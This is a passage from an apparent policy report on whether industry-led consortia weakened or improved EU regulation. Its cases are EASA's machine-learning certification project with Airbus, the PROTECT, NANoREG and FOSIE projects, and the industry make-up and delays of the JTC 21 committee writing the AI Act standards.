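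In the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers also can't use it for functions whose failure would be worse than "major", the middle of aviation's usual five severity categories. These limits keep the least understood systems out of functions where failure would be most dangerous. The first edition leaves out cybersecurity and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

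The standard is also late. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE then held an open consultation. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date, and by autumn EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December. The committee's two chairs work for Airbus and Thales, a maker of aviation electronics.

### A project without the regulator in charge

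HUCAN, another project funded under Horizon Europe, set out to design a new way of certifying highly automated aviation systems. Its funding came through SESAR 3, a partnership between the EU and the aviation sector. The consultancy Deep Blue coordinated the project, whose partners included Dutch, German and Italian research centres, the European University Institute and D-Flight, an Italian drone traffic company.

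*Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024), a report from the HUCAN project, compares methods from EASA, its US counterpart, the US Air Force and road transport. Its account of EASA's approach includes MLEAP's interim process. SESAR 3, the project's funder, exercised some control over the work. It rejected the report's first edition in July 2024, and the partners finished a second one a month later. The project later produced a certification method and design guidelines, which the partners tried out on case studies, according to CORDIS's *Holistic Unified Certification Approach for Novel systems based on advanced automation*.

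None of the partners that approved the report was an aircraft manufacturer, so HUCAN was less open than MLEAP to the suspicion that a manufacturer had steered it. But no regulator was waiting for its results. EASA's September 2026 paper includes MLEAP in its list of recent AI work and doesn't mention HUCAN. This is weak evidence, since HUCAN wasn't EASA's project, but it suggests that keeping manufacturers out of a consortium achieves little if the regulator has no plan to use the results.

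### Did EASA learn, or did Airbus steer?

The first of the four questions is whether the rule changed. In this case, there was no earlier rule on machine learning to weaken. Developers had only the standards for conventional software, which a neural network can't fully meet. The joint projects helped open a route to approval that had been largely closed.

Making machine learning easier to certify favours industry, and EASA was open about this. Its stated aims for MLEAP were to "streamline" certification and to ease some of the remaining limits on accepting machine learning in safety-critical uses. Passengers also benefit if the new systems prevent accidents, but only if the evidence is good enough to keep unsafe systems out. EASA published its objectives before the project began, so outsiders can compare the results with them, and the consortium reported that it couldn't fully meet several.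 A group that only wanted easy approvals would have had reason to declare its methods sufficient. But it might also have admitted the shortfall in the hope that EASA would drop a requirement nobody could meet, which is another reason to watch what happens to the generalisation guarantee.

EASA published its first draft guidance 14 months after its first plan for AI, while the joint committee has spent about seven years on its standard. Working with Daedalean probably helped EASA. But the comparison favors EASA, because an agency can issue guidance without getting competitors to agree on every clause. MLEAP designed its process for models that finish learning before use, but the technology has since advanced. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its third guidance paper, which adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that may operate with no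 person present (EASA, 2026).

The evidence is most encouraging on the last question, whether the regulator could check what it was told. EASA assigned one of its own specialists to lead its side of each technical topic. It had access to the models and data, and it published the reports and owns their copyright. Airbus Protect managed the consortium, but the technical lead came from LNE, which belongs to the French state and has evaluated more than 950 AI systems since 2008. LNE isn't entirely detached, since it has a partnership agreement with Airbus and sells certification for AI development, but it had less to gain from a lenient rule than an aircraft maker did.

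The data are a weaker point because outside researchers can repeat only the experiments that used public data. For the speech system, Airbus supplied 150 hours of recordings, while the four outside datasets totaled about 34 hours, according to slides from the closing event in EASA (2024). EASA could ask to examine the Airbus recordings, which were the only ones that included Chinese accents.

An Airbus subsidiary led the research, Airbus provided much of the test material, and an Airbus employee now co-chairs the committee writing the standard. This doesn't show that Airbus weakened the research or the standard. But if its engineers overlooked a hazard when choosing the data, colleagues with the same training and experience may well overlook it again on the committee, and EASA's specialists would have to spot it themselves.

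## What did other EU-funded consortia do to the rules they fed?

In MLEAP, EASA chose the questions and an aircraft maker's subsidiary managed the work. Three earlier EU-funded projects divided these jobs differently. A regulator ran the project on the side effects of medicines, a government ministry ran the one on nanomaterials, and an industry-funded institute ran the one on chemicals in food.

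### Medicines: PROTECT

Once a drug is on sale, regulators learn about many of its rarer side effects from reports sent in by doctors, patients and companies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects these reports in a database called EudraVigilance. A single report shows only that someone fell ill after taking a drug, which may be a coincidence, so analysts look for *disproportionality*. Suppose 4% of the reports about one drug mention liver injury, but only 1% of the reports about all other drugs do. The ratio of 4 is a reason to look more closely. Analysts can calculate such ratios in several ways and set the threshold for an alarm high or low. Little research had compared these choices across many databases.

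The PROTECT project set out to do this, among other things, between September 2009 and April 2015. The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a joint venture of the EU and the pharmaceutical industry, funded the project. Companies supplied about half of IMI's resources, largely through loaned staff and other help in kind. IMI chose medicines monitoring as one of its first topics in 2008, and EMA then assembled a consortium to work on it. EMA's *PROTECT* (2013) lists 31 partners, with EMA as coordinator and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) as deputy coordinator.

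The partners tried the usual methods on databases belonging to companies, national regulators and international organisations. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) explains that the threshold for an alarm mattered much more than the formula for the ratio. Analysing subgroups of reports separately also helped a good deal, but *stratification*, which adjusts for differences between subgroups and combines them into one figure, did not. Several organisations routinely stratified their data and very few looked at subgroups, so the finding gave them a reason to change their practice.

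EMA was already using PROTECT's recommendations to revise its guidance on finding signals in EudraVigilance. It had also adopted a database, built by the project, of the side effects listed in the official product information for every drug with EU-wide approval. Staff can use it to see whether a suspected side effect is new without searching the documents by hand. The partners expected some of their work on *confounding* to enter the next edition of a European guide to research methods. (Confounding occurs when, for example, a drug seems to cause heart attacks because people with weak hearts are more likely to take it.)

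PROTECT's methods for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks made slower progress. The partners had planned to train national regulators to use them, but EMA had its own project on the subject and wanted its committee members and senior assessors to do the teaching. The methods also relied on a standard summary table that EMA introduced only in February 2015, two months before PROTECT ended. EMA was quicker to accept tools that helped its staff search for problems than ones that might have changed how its committees reach decisions.

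Companies had a say in PROTECT's research agenda but did not set it alone, although campaigners have complained that companies set IMI's agenda. For its largest group of studies, the consortium picked combinations of a drug and a side effect, such as antidepressants and hip fractures. It drew on published research, EMA's records, and suggestions from companies and other partners. It looked for the kinds of problem behind most decisions to withdraw a drug or substantially change its product information. Companies trying to protect their sales are unlikely to have chosen that criterion. The researchers also registered their study plans publicly, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result.

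Companies could still decide where to put their effort. GSK withdrew from the replication work so that its investigator could concentrate on other PROTECT studies, and two planned replications fell through. One was on whether calcium channel blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, are linked to cancer. A second team couldn't get suitable access to its data, and Denmark's medicines regulator never delivered its results on the same question. The project produced only one study of it, in a British database. Nothing suggests that GSK was avoiding the subject. But when partners contribute work instead of money, a safety question can go unanswered without anyone deciding to drop it.

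PROTECT's final report is the consortium's own account, so its claims of success need some discounting. It does include failures, though. A search of British general practitioners' records didn't catch any of about 500 known safety problems before EMA did. In another study, pregnant women reported their medicines online, but only 464 of the 1,555 who were due to give birth during the study told the researchers how the pregnancy had ended.

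### Nanomaterials: NANoREG

Nanomaterials contain particles so small that they can behave differently from larger grains of the same substance, which can make ordinary safety tests unreliable. For example, a laboratory measuring how well a powder dissolves may mistake tiny floating particles for dissolved material.

Many standard chemical tests come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The NanoSafety Cluster's *The Malta Initiative* explains that if a laboratory follows an OECD test guideline and the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice, authorities in every member country must accept its data. A company then needs to run the test only once.

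The NANoREG project ran from March 2013 to February 2017 to find out which tests would work for nanomaterials. The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and the Environment coordinated more than 85 institutions, some of them in South Korea and Brazil. According to Ideaconsult's *FP7 NANOREG*, the budget was about €50 million, of which the EU paid €10 million. Most of the rest came from the partners and from national and regional sources.

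NANoREG began with a list of 16 questions that regulators needed answered. The partners then had to use the same core materials from selected suppliers, prepare them in the same way and upload their results to a shared platform. Without such rules, two laboratories might disagree about a substance only because they had bought different versions of it. In its final report, the project judged that most of the questions had been at least partly answered (NANoREG, 2017).

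Some of the results were unwelcome for manufacturers. In an inhalation study, rats that breathed cerium dioxide particles for a year developed lung inflammation and scarring. Some harm appeared even at the lowest dose, although that result was not statistically significant. The researchers found no visible tumours after 24 or 30 months. According to NANoREG (2017), when the project ended, the partners published all their experimental data, more than 20,000 data points from over 6,000 experiments, so anyone who suspected a recommended test was too lenient could look at the measurements behind it.

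NANoREG also checked whether ten OECD guidelines worked for nanomaterials, and proposed changes and new guidelines. But neither the consortium nor the Dutch ministry could adopt them. In 2017 Germany asked the European Commission for money and political support to finish such work. This led to the Malta Initiative, a voluntary group backed by 18 European countries, the Commission, the EU's chemicals agency and an industry body. Ten of the 11 people listed on its board came from public authorities or research, and one came from the chemical company Solvay. The trade association NIA joined a related EU project that was working on seven guidelines. NIA said openly in *Nano in test-guidelines and regulations* (2019) that it wanted industry's views considered.

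The first of the relevant guidelines came out in 2022, five years after NANoREG ended. It covers measuring particle size, for which NANoREG had written an electron microscope procedure. Three German federal bodies developed the guideline with 29 other institutions, and the German environment ministry paid for the work, according to Analytik NEWS's *New OECD test guideline for determining the particle size of nanomaterials*.

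A test for dustiness took longer. Dusty powders get into the air easily, where workers may inhale them. NANoREG compared three ways of measuring dustiness, and by 2017 its work on two of them had contributed to draft European standards. The OECD published a dustiness guideline on 2 July 2026, together with one on how fast nanomaterials dissolve, which NANoREG had also studied. National Law Review's *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials* (2026) describes both. They appeared more than 13 years after NANoREG began and nine after it ended. Because other projects also worked on these subjects, the dates show how long regulators waited for a test, not how long the OECD took to approve NANoREG's version.

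Money was part of the problem. Research grants pay people to invent a method, but for a guideline, laboratories must also repeat one another's measurements and governments must agree on the text. That can easily take longer than a four-year grant. In March 2024, the Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2024), warned that it was uncertain how Europe would identify and meet future needs without funding. That month, the Malta Initiative (2024) published a list of tests that were still needed but not covered by any OECD project.

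The guideline could have been this late without anyone blocking it. Companies had reasons to want it sooner, since NANoREG's report describes uncertainty over safety as bad for investment. But people who worked with dusty powders in those years had the most to lose from the delay.

### Food chemicals: FOSIE and the threshold of toxicological concern

FOSIE, a project on assessing the risks of chemicals in food, ran from January 2000 to January 2003. The EU funded it through the Fifth Framework Programme, one of its multi-year research programmes, according to ILSI Europe's *FOSIE*. ILSI Europe coordinated the project. It is the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, a research organisation funded by industry.

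The partners mainly reviewed existing science. One aim was to work out how much testing different chemicals need. According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, industry would get a clearer idea of what data regulators wanted, so that it could develop products "without unnecessary testing". *Risk Characterisation of Chemicals in Food and Diet* (Renwick, Barlow and colleagues, 2003), published in a toxicology journal, sets out the project's main result, a framework for assessing risks.

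ILSI Europe also promoted a method called the *threshold of toxicological concern*. It is for substances that people consume in tiny amounts and that nobody has properly tested, such as impurities in additives. An assessor uses what toxicologists know about other chemicals to find a daily dose that is unlikely to do harm, instead of testing each substance.

*Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) describes how the main thresholds were derived. Researchers collected animal studies of 613 chemicals and sorted them into three classes, using 33 questions that are mostly about chemical structure. Class I contains simple substances that the body handles well, and Class III contains substances whose structure gives no reason to assume that they are safe. For each chemical, the researchers took the highest dose that had caused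 no observed harm, using the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. To set the threshold for each class, they found the dose below which 5% of these values fell and divided it by 100 for safety. Stricter thresholds for two groups of especially toxic substances came from other data.

| Type of substance | Threshold per kg of body weight per day | For a 60 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| May damage DNA or cause cancer | 0.0025 µg | 0.15 µg |
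| Organophosphates and carbamates (many are insecticides) | 0.3 µg | 18 µg |
| Class III | 1.5 µg | 90 µg |
| Class II | 9 µg | 540 µg |
| Class I | 30 µg | 1,800 µg |

Suppose a chemist finds an unknown impurity in a soup, at 200 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) per kilogram. Someone who weighs 60 kg and eats 100 g of the soup a day takes in 20 µg. If the impurity belongs to Class III, this is well below the threshold of 90 µg, and the assessor can prioritize other work. Someone who eats 500 g takes in 100 µg, which is above the threshold, so the assessor needs other evidence. If the impurity's structure suggests it could damage DNA, even the smaller portion contains more than 130 times the permitted dose.

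The scientific case for the method is good as long as assessors use it only for screening. Food contains traces of far more substances than laboratories could test, and each animal study takes time and money and kills animals. Limits on the method's use also protect consumers. Assessors may not apply it where EU food law requires toxicity data, so a company can't use it to avoid a compulsory test. They must also use adequate data on the substance itself if these exist. In 2014 experts at a workshop held by the World Health Organization and EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, judged the method fit for screening low doses.

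But a low probability of harm still leaves some risk. Class III contained 448 of the tested chemicals, so about 22 of them had a no-harm dose less than 100 times the threshold, and an unknown substance could resemble one of those. The Class II threshold is weaker still because it rests on only 28 chemicals, so one or two of them largely determine the cutoff for the lowest 5%. EFSA's scientists recognised this in 2012 and recommended treating Class II substances as if they were in Class III. Participants in the 2014 workshop preferred to keep Class II for the time being, and the 2019 guidance kept it. This made the threshold for those substances six times as high as under the 2012 recommendation, although no larger set of data had replaced the 28 chemicals.

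### The dispute over EFSA's experts

EFSA set up a working group on the method in 2008. Its members included Susan Barlow and Alan Boobis, who had helped write FOSIE's final report. The campaign group PAN Europe later obtained internal documents and claimed in *EFSA had no control over infiltration of toxics working group* that Barlow had put the working group together without the checks EFSA's own rules required.

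In December 2011 PAN Europe published an analysis of the members' backgrounds and called the group heavily biased. Ten of the 13 had previously promoted the method, according to Food Packaging Forum's *TTC* (2014). That number doesn't show how many had taken money from industry, since scientists may also promote a method because they think it works, and those who know it best have often helped develop it. Even so, a group made up mostly of supporters is more likely to discuss how to use a method than whether to use it.

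At a 2012 meeting, an EFSA official saw no reason to worry about the authority's earlier work because its experts "had always been independent", according to minutes EFSA published. Callaghan (2014) reported in *EFSA guilty of 'maladministration'* that EFSA gave its views on PAN Europe's specific allegations only after the European Ombudsman had opened an inquiry. In March 2014 the Ombudsman found maladministration because EFSA's inadequate response had left the public with the impression of a potential conflict of interest.

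In its reply, EFSA (2014) pointed out that the Ombudsman did not dispute that it had followed its decision-making process. This was fair, but the reply left out the Ombudsman's criticism of two meetings EFSA organised with ILSI, according to Food Packaging Forum's *EFSA responds to criticism* (2014). The Ombudsman was judging how EFSA had handled the complaint, so a finding of maladministration is little evidence of whether the thresholds are safe.

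EFSA has since rewritten its rules on competing interests more than once. The latest version, *Decision of the Executive Director on Competing Interest Management* (2025), covers its panels, working groups and outsourced work. PAN Europe was not satisfied with the earlier changes, and complained in 2021 that most of the experts behind the 2019 guidance were familiar names of questionable independence. Juliane Kleiner, who co-wrote the guidance, had coordinated FOSIE for ILSI Europe before moving to EFSA in the 2000s. By 2019 she had worked for the public authority for well over a decade, so the move is weak evidence of industry influence on that text. It does show that people who worked on a consortium's ideas can bring them to a regulator, even if nobody cites the project.

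Reconsidering the thresholds would require better data, and More and colleagues called for a review of the databases behind them. They also mentioned that a research programme of the European chemical industry's trade association was sponsoring a new database on substances that cause cancer. If EFSA uses it, outside toxicologists should be able to see which studies the compilers included and which they left out.

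### Which differences mattered?

| | PROTECT | NANoREG | FOSIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | EMA, with GSK as deputy | Dutch ministry | ILSI Europe |
| Who chose the questions | IMI chose the topic, and regulators, companies and academics the studies | Regulators | ILSI Europe and its partners, within an EU programme |
| Who held the data | Mostly the partners that already had them | The project, which published them | The project mainly reviewed existing studies |
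| Route into the rules | EMA revised its own guidance | OECD members had to agree | EFSA adopted a method that ILSI Europe promoted separately |
| Time from the project's end | None, as EMA began before it ended | Five to nine years for tests on related subjects | Nine years to EFSA's first opinion on the method |

Three hand-picked cases can't show how often joint projects distort or improve rules. Projects that had no effect on any rule also tend to leave less of a record, so they are easy to miss.

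In these cases, speed depended more on whether a public body could issue the rule itself than on whether it led the project. EMA could put PROTECT's findings into its own guidance at once, as EASA did with MLEAP's interim results. The Dutch ministry led a larger project, with open data and questions from regulators, but had to wait for the OECD.

The amount of industry money doesn't explain which project caused the most distrust. Companies supplied around half of IMI's resources, but EMA ran PROTECT, and the partners tested the same methods on several organisations' data. FOSIE had EU funding, yet the method its coordinator promoted became the three projects' most controversial legacy, largely because EFSA asked a group dominated by the method's supporters to judge it. EFSA could have given sceptical toxicologists more of the group's 13 seats with little downside and without excluding anyone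 who understood the method.

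## Who writes Europe's AI standards, and has it worked?

PAN Europe could look into the backgrounds of EFSA's 13 experts because it knew who they were. The committee that writes the standards for the EU's AI Act doesn't publish its members' names or employers, so outsiders can't easily look into their backgrounds.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It is strictest with *high-risk* systems, such as software used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable data and make the systems accurate, but the law leaves many details open. For example, it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without defining how much risk that is. According to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, developers can assess most high-risk systems themselves. Most developers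 will probably rely on harmonised standards, so a gap in a standard could go unnoticed until a system harms someone.

Earlier harmonised standards dealt with hazards such as flammable toys. The AI Act is the first law to use such standards to protect fundamental rights as well. Engineers can measure how often a hiring program rejects women and men, but they can't determine by measurement how large a difference the law should tolerate. The usual reason for putting company engineers on a committee is their knowledge of the technology, which gives them no special authority on what is fair.

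### Inside JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission didn't ask the third body, ETSI, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

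Most experts reach JTC 21 through a national standards organisation, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. A company pays a fee to join the national organisation and can then ask for a place in its delegation. The experts write drafts in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. The national organisations cast the votes. Each one consults a "mirror committee" of its own members, agrees on a position and sends a delegation to present it.

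The four EU-funded groups that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and trade unions have no vote, but they have some influence over the drafting. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the law. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental group ECOS mostly just follows the work. The Commission has also funded projects that help civil society and small companies take part. Even so, experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and one from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents took nine months.

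Seven European Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit that oversees how the AI Act is carried out. They don't write the text, but the Commission says their early comments on drafts can save time. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess standards, it often found problems so late that it had to reject a standard or ask for another revision.

The committee's working documents are confidential. Its code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who made a remark, or that person's employer, unless the person agrees or the official minutes include it. Some Commission officials can log in to the committee's online platform, but for each expert it shows only the national organisation that appointed them. The Commission therefore told the Ombudsman that it had no official figures on how many members worked for companies.

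### How many members work for companies?

In early 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published its own count of JTC 21's members. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned their work on the committee, and added others who were named by colleagues on LinkedIn or listed on conference pages. They identified 143 people, including 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The article doesn't give affiliations for the other 29. The researchers counted the consultants with the companies and concluded that 55% of the members represented corporate interests.

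A year later the European Commission told the Ombudsman almost the opposite, citing a questionnaire that the committee's own group on inclusiveness began in March 2025. In it, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission didn't define "independents" or give the number of replies, and people need a login to see the results. The Commission had earlier acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied most participants.

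The membership may have changed between the two claims, or both could describe the same people. The table uses the 143 names from LinkedIn.

| How the 24 consultants count | Companies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| With the companies | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| As independents | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

A consultant might be working for Microsoft, a hospital or a government ministry. JTC 21 doesn't make consultants declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so outsiders can't identify their clients and neither row is clearly right. Whether industry has a majority depends largely on how these 24 consultants are counted.

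Both samples also have problems. The Commission has said there are more than 200 experts, so the LinkedIn list is missing dozens of them. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume a bias in who lists their membership online. That seems too confident, because consultants win work by advertising their expertise and civil servants don't. The questionnaire may be biased in the other direction if people who care about diversity were more likely to fill it in.

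### Why a headcount isn't enough

Since national organisations cast the votes, the membership of their mirror committees may matter more than the membership of JTC 21. A few of these organisations publish membership lists. Industry supplies more than half of the French committee's members, and civil society 4%. The British committee, which still takes part despite Brexit, has 89 members, two of them from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members come from industry. These figures, also from Corporate Europe Observatory, are better evidence than its LinkedIn count because they come from the organisations' own lists.

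A multinational can join the national organisation of every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment from another country's expert when both worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Nobody can check the anonymous account, but the rules make it plausible. In meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, so they may not realise that several speakers work for one company.

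Many listed members also do little. An official active in one national committee estimated that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. Large technology companies can afford to pay employees to do this work. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, and JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. A delegation's head must present the position agreed at home, but can influence the debate that leads to it.

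More than half of the company representatives on the LinkedIn list work for European firms, most of which seem to have sent only one person. Nearly a quarter work for US firms. The list includes four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei. The industry members include both small medical device makers that want one clear European rule and multinationals that would rather follow the same rule worldwide. Their interests conflicted in the committee's biggest known dispute.

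### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

CEN and CENELEC have agreed with two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, to prioritize international work that meets European needs. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. An expert who edited the international text has therefore influenced the European draft before JTC 21 starts work.

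Article 17 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a *quality management system*, a set of documented procedures covering areas such as design, testing and record-keeping. In 2023, ISO and IEC published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee edited it and later became JTC 21's editor for the same subject. According to an anonymous expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21, large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001.

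The AI Act uses "risk" to mean risk to people's health, safety or rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 uses it to mean risk to the organisation, which can include missed opportunities and lost profit. Suppose a bank's software wrongly turns down some loan applicants. Under the ISO definition, the bank could weigh the cost of complaints against the money the software saves and decide to leave the software unchanged. Under the AI Act, it has to consider what happens to the applicants. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, raised a second objection, that ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act is about products.

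The committee eventually agreed to go through the subject line by line, following international standards only where they fitted. The European Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled that it couldn't satisfy Article 17. Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that this delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

Some companies wanted a text that would have protected the public less, but they didn't get it. Their motive may have been innocent, since a firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would save money if Europe accepted it too. The Commission could check the proposal against a law that defined the public interest in writing, and it had the power to refuse. A mismatch in the meaning of a central term is also fairly easy to find. Officials would find it harder to notice that an accuracy test omits the cases where a system performs worst.

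The Commission also looked for problems of that kind when it reviewed the draft AI standards in February 2025. It used its own staff, although it had previously paid the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess standards in other fields. Ernst & Young has people on JTC 21, so it would have been reviewing their work.

The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together and their scope. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman doesn't list any changes that followed. Hallensleben had said that many participants preferred standards describing best practice to enforceable requirements, so it would be useful to know whether the drafts became stricter after the review. Outsiders can compare the public-comment draft with the final text, but most of the bargaining happens before that draft is released.

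### Why the standards are late

JTC 21 has missed two deadlines, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records in its updated timeline.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requested the standards |
| July 2024 | The EU published the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updated its request and extended the deadline |
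| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline |
| July 2026 | The EU postponed the high-risk rules, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Official Journal cited EN 18286 |

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, but the Official Journal cited it only on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. Announcements therefore date the standard to either month. Companies could read and follow the text in the summer, but the presumption of conformity began only in October. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development at that point.

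The first deadline was probably never realistic. It gave the committee 23 months, and the law was not yet final for the first 14. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from request to citation, and would probably have taken less without the argument over ISO/IEC 42001. Some of the remaining standards also cover hard technical subjects. The MLEAP partners struggled to measure whether a dataset was complete, even for a single aviation system, and JTC 21 needs data requirements that suit everything from hiring software to medical devices.

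Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work in the international committees. There is no direct evidence of this, and other factors are enough to explain the delay. Whether companies gain from it depends on when the law's high-risk rules take effect. If the rules had taken effect on time, firms would have had to comply without a standard to rely on, which is hardest for small firms.

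The EU instead postponed the start dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists late standards and the late appointment of national authorities among its reasons. Rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

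The postponement gave companies more time to release systems that are exempt from the new requirements. If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can generally keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the requirements, provided that the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could still be on sale, unchanged, in 2030. Developers update software often, so many systems will lose the exemption sooner, but people who apply for jobs in the meantime will have less protection than the original law promised.

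The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. Fixed dates are safer, because under that proposal every month the committee spent arguing could have postponed its members' own obligations.

### What the first standard covers

EN 18286 sets out how an organisation should run a quality management system for AI, including who is responsible for what, which documents to keep and how to control a system from design to retirement. It applies in every sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying that "This standard changes everything." ANEC's experts worked on the standard from the beginning and argued for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), so consumers had some voice in the text.

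Following EN 18286 helps a developer meet Article 17, but it can't show that a particular system is accurate or fair. Good procedures make it more likely that someone will test a hiring program for bias and record the result, though they don't determine how much bias is acceptable. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" while the harm remained. The problem lies partly in the law, because Article 17 requires a management system. JTC 21 also hasn't finished the standards that would specify what evidence a developer needs about a system's data, accuracy and robustness.

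Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that CEN and CENELEC announced measures to publish EN 18286 sooner, while its draft was out for comment. If the committee shortened its consultations, consumer and trade union representatives would be the first to fall behind, because groups with one or two experts need more time to read a draft than companies with ten.

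Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission bypass the standards committee by adopting its own common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, even though CEN and CENELEC had already missed both deadlines. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

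This caution is understandable, because the Commission would probably have to ask many of the same companies for help. But if officials reject a poor standard without a replacement ready, thousands of firms will have nothing to follow. That puts officials under pressure to accept a mediocre text, and companies on the committee know it. The Commission's power to refuse would be more credible if it had even a partial draft of its own, covering the few most important tests.

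For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Commission hasn't requested any standards and relies on a code of practice.

### Who answers for the result?

Under the EU Court of Justice's rulings in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the standards a private committee writes "form part of EU law", and the Commission has to supervise the committee.

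Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both judgments when it complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings, and to ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission had told the group in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry that September, called this position difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

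In its more careful reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the final text, but maintained that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the technical content. It also refused to treat drafts and minutes like finished standards. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment doesn't apply before then, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

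The legal point remains open. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The commercial argument has some force for drafts, because CEN and CENELEC's members sell the finished texts and few people would pay for something they could read for free. It has very little force for names, because nobody would buy a list of experts and their employers, and several national organisations already publish one for their own AI committees.

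Keeping some of the discussion private is easier to justify, because an engineer may be more willing to admit that a test has a weakness if the remark won't be published under her name. But the committee could keep individual remarks private and still publish its members' names and employers and, for consultants, who is paying them.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 and found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave the finished standards a meaningful review and was working to involve civil society more, but still stressed that transparency was important and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more of it. The Ombudsman judged the officials' work fairly, but the inquiry couldn't establish whether the standards will protect people because most of them don't exist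 yet.

Encouragement may not achieve much with private organisations that set their own rules, but the Commission now has an opportunity to go further. Its October 2026 proposal to reform European standards would replace a 2012 regulation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. The EUbusiness summary of the plans mentions better representation for smaller companies. Parliament and the Council could add a duty to publish each expert's employer and paying clients, which would cost little and shouldn't slow the drafting.

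## When did joint aviation committees speed up safety rules, and when did they stall them?

Joint safety work has a much longer history in American aviation than in European AI. Since the 1990s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has worked on safety with airlines, manufacturers and unions. Some of this work led to quick agreement, but one rule took 20 years.

### A team that didn't wait for rules

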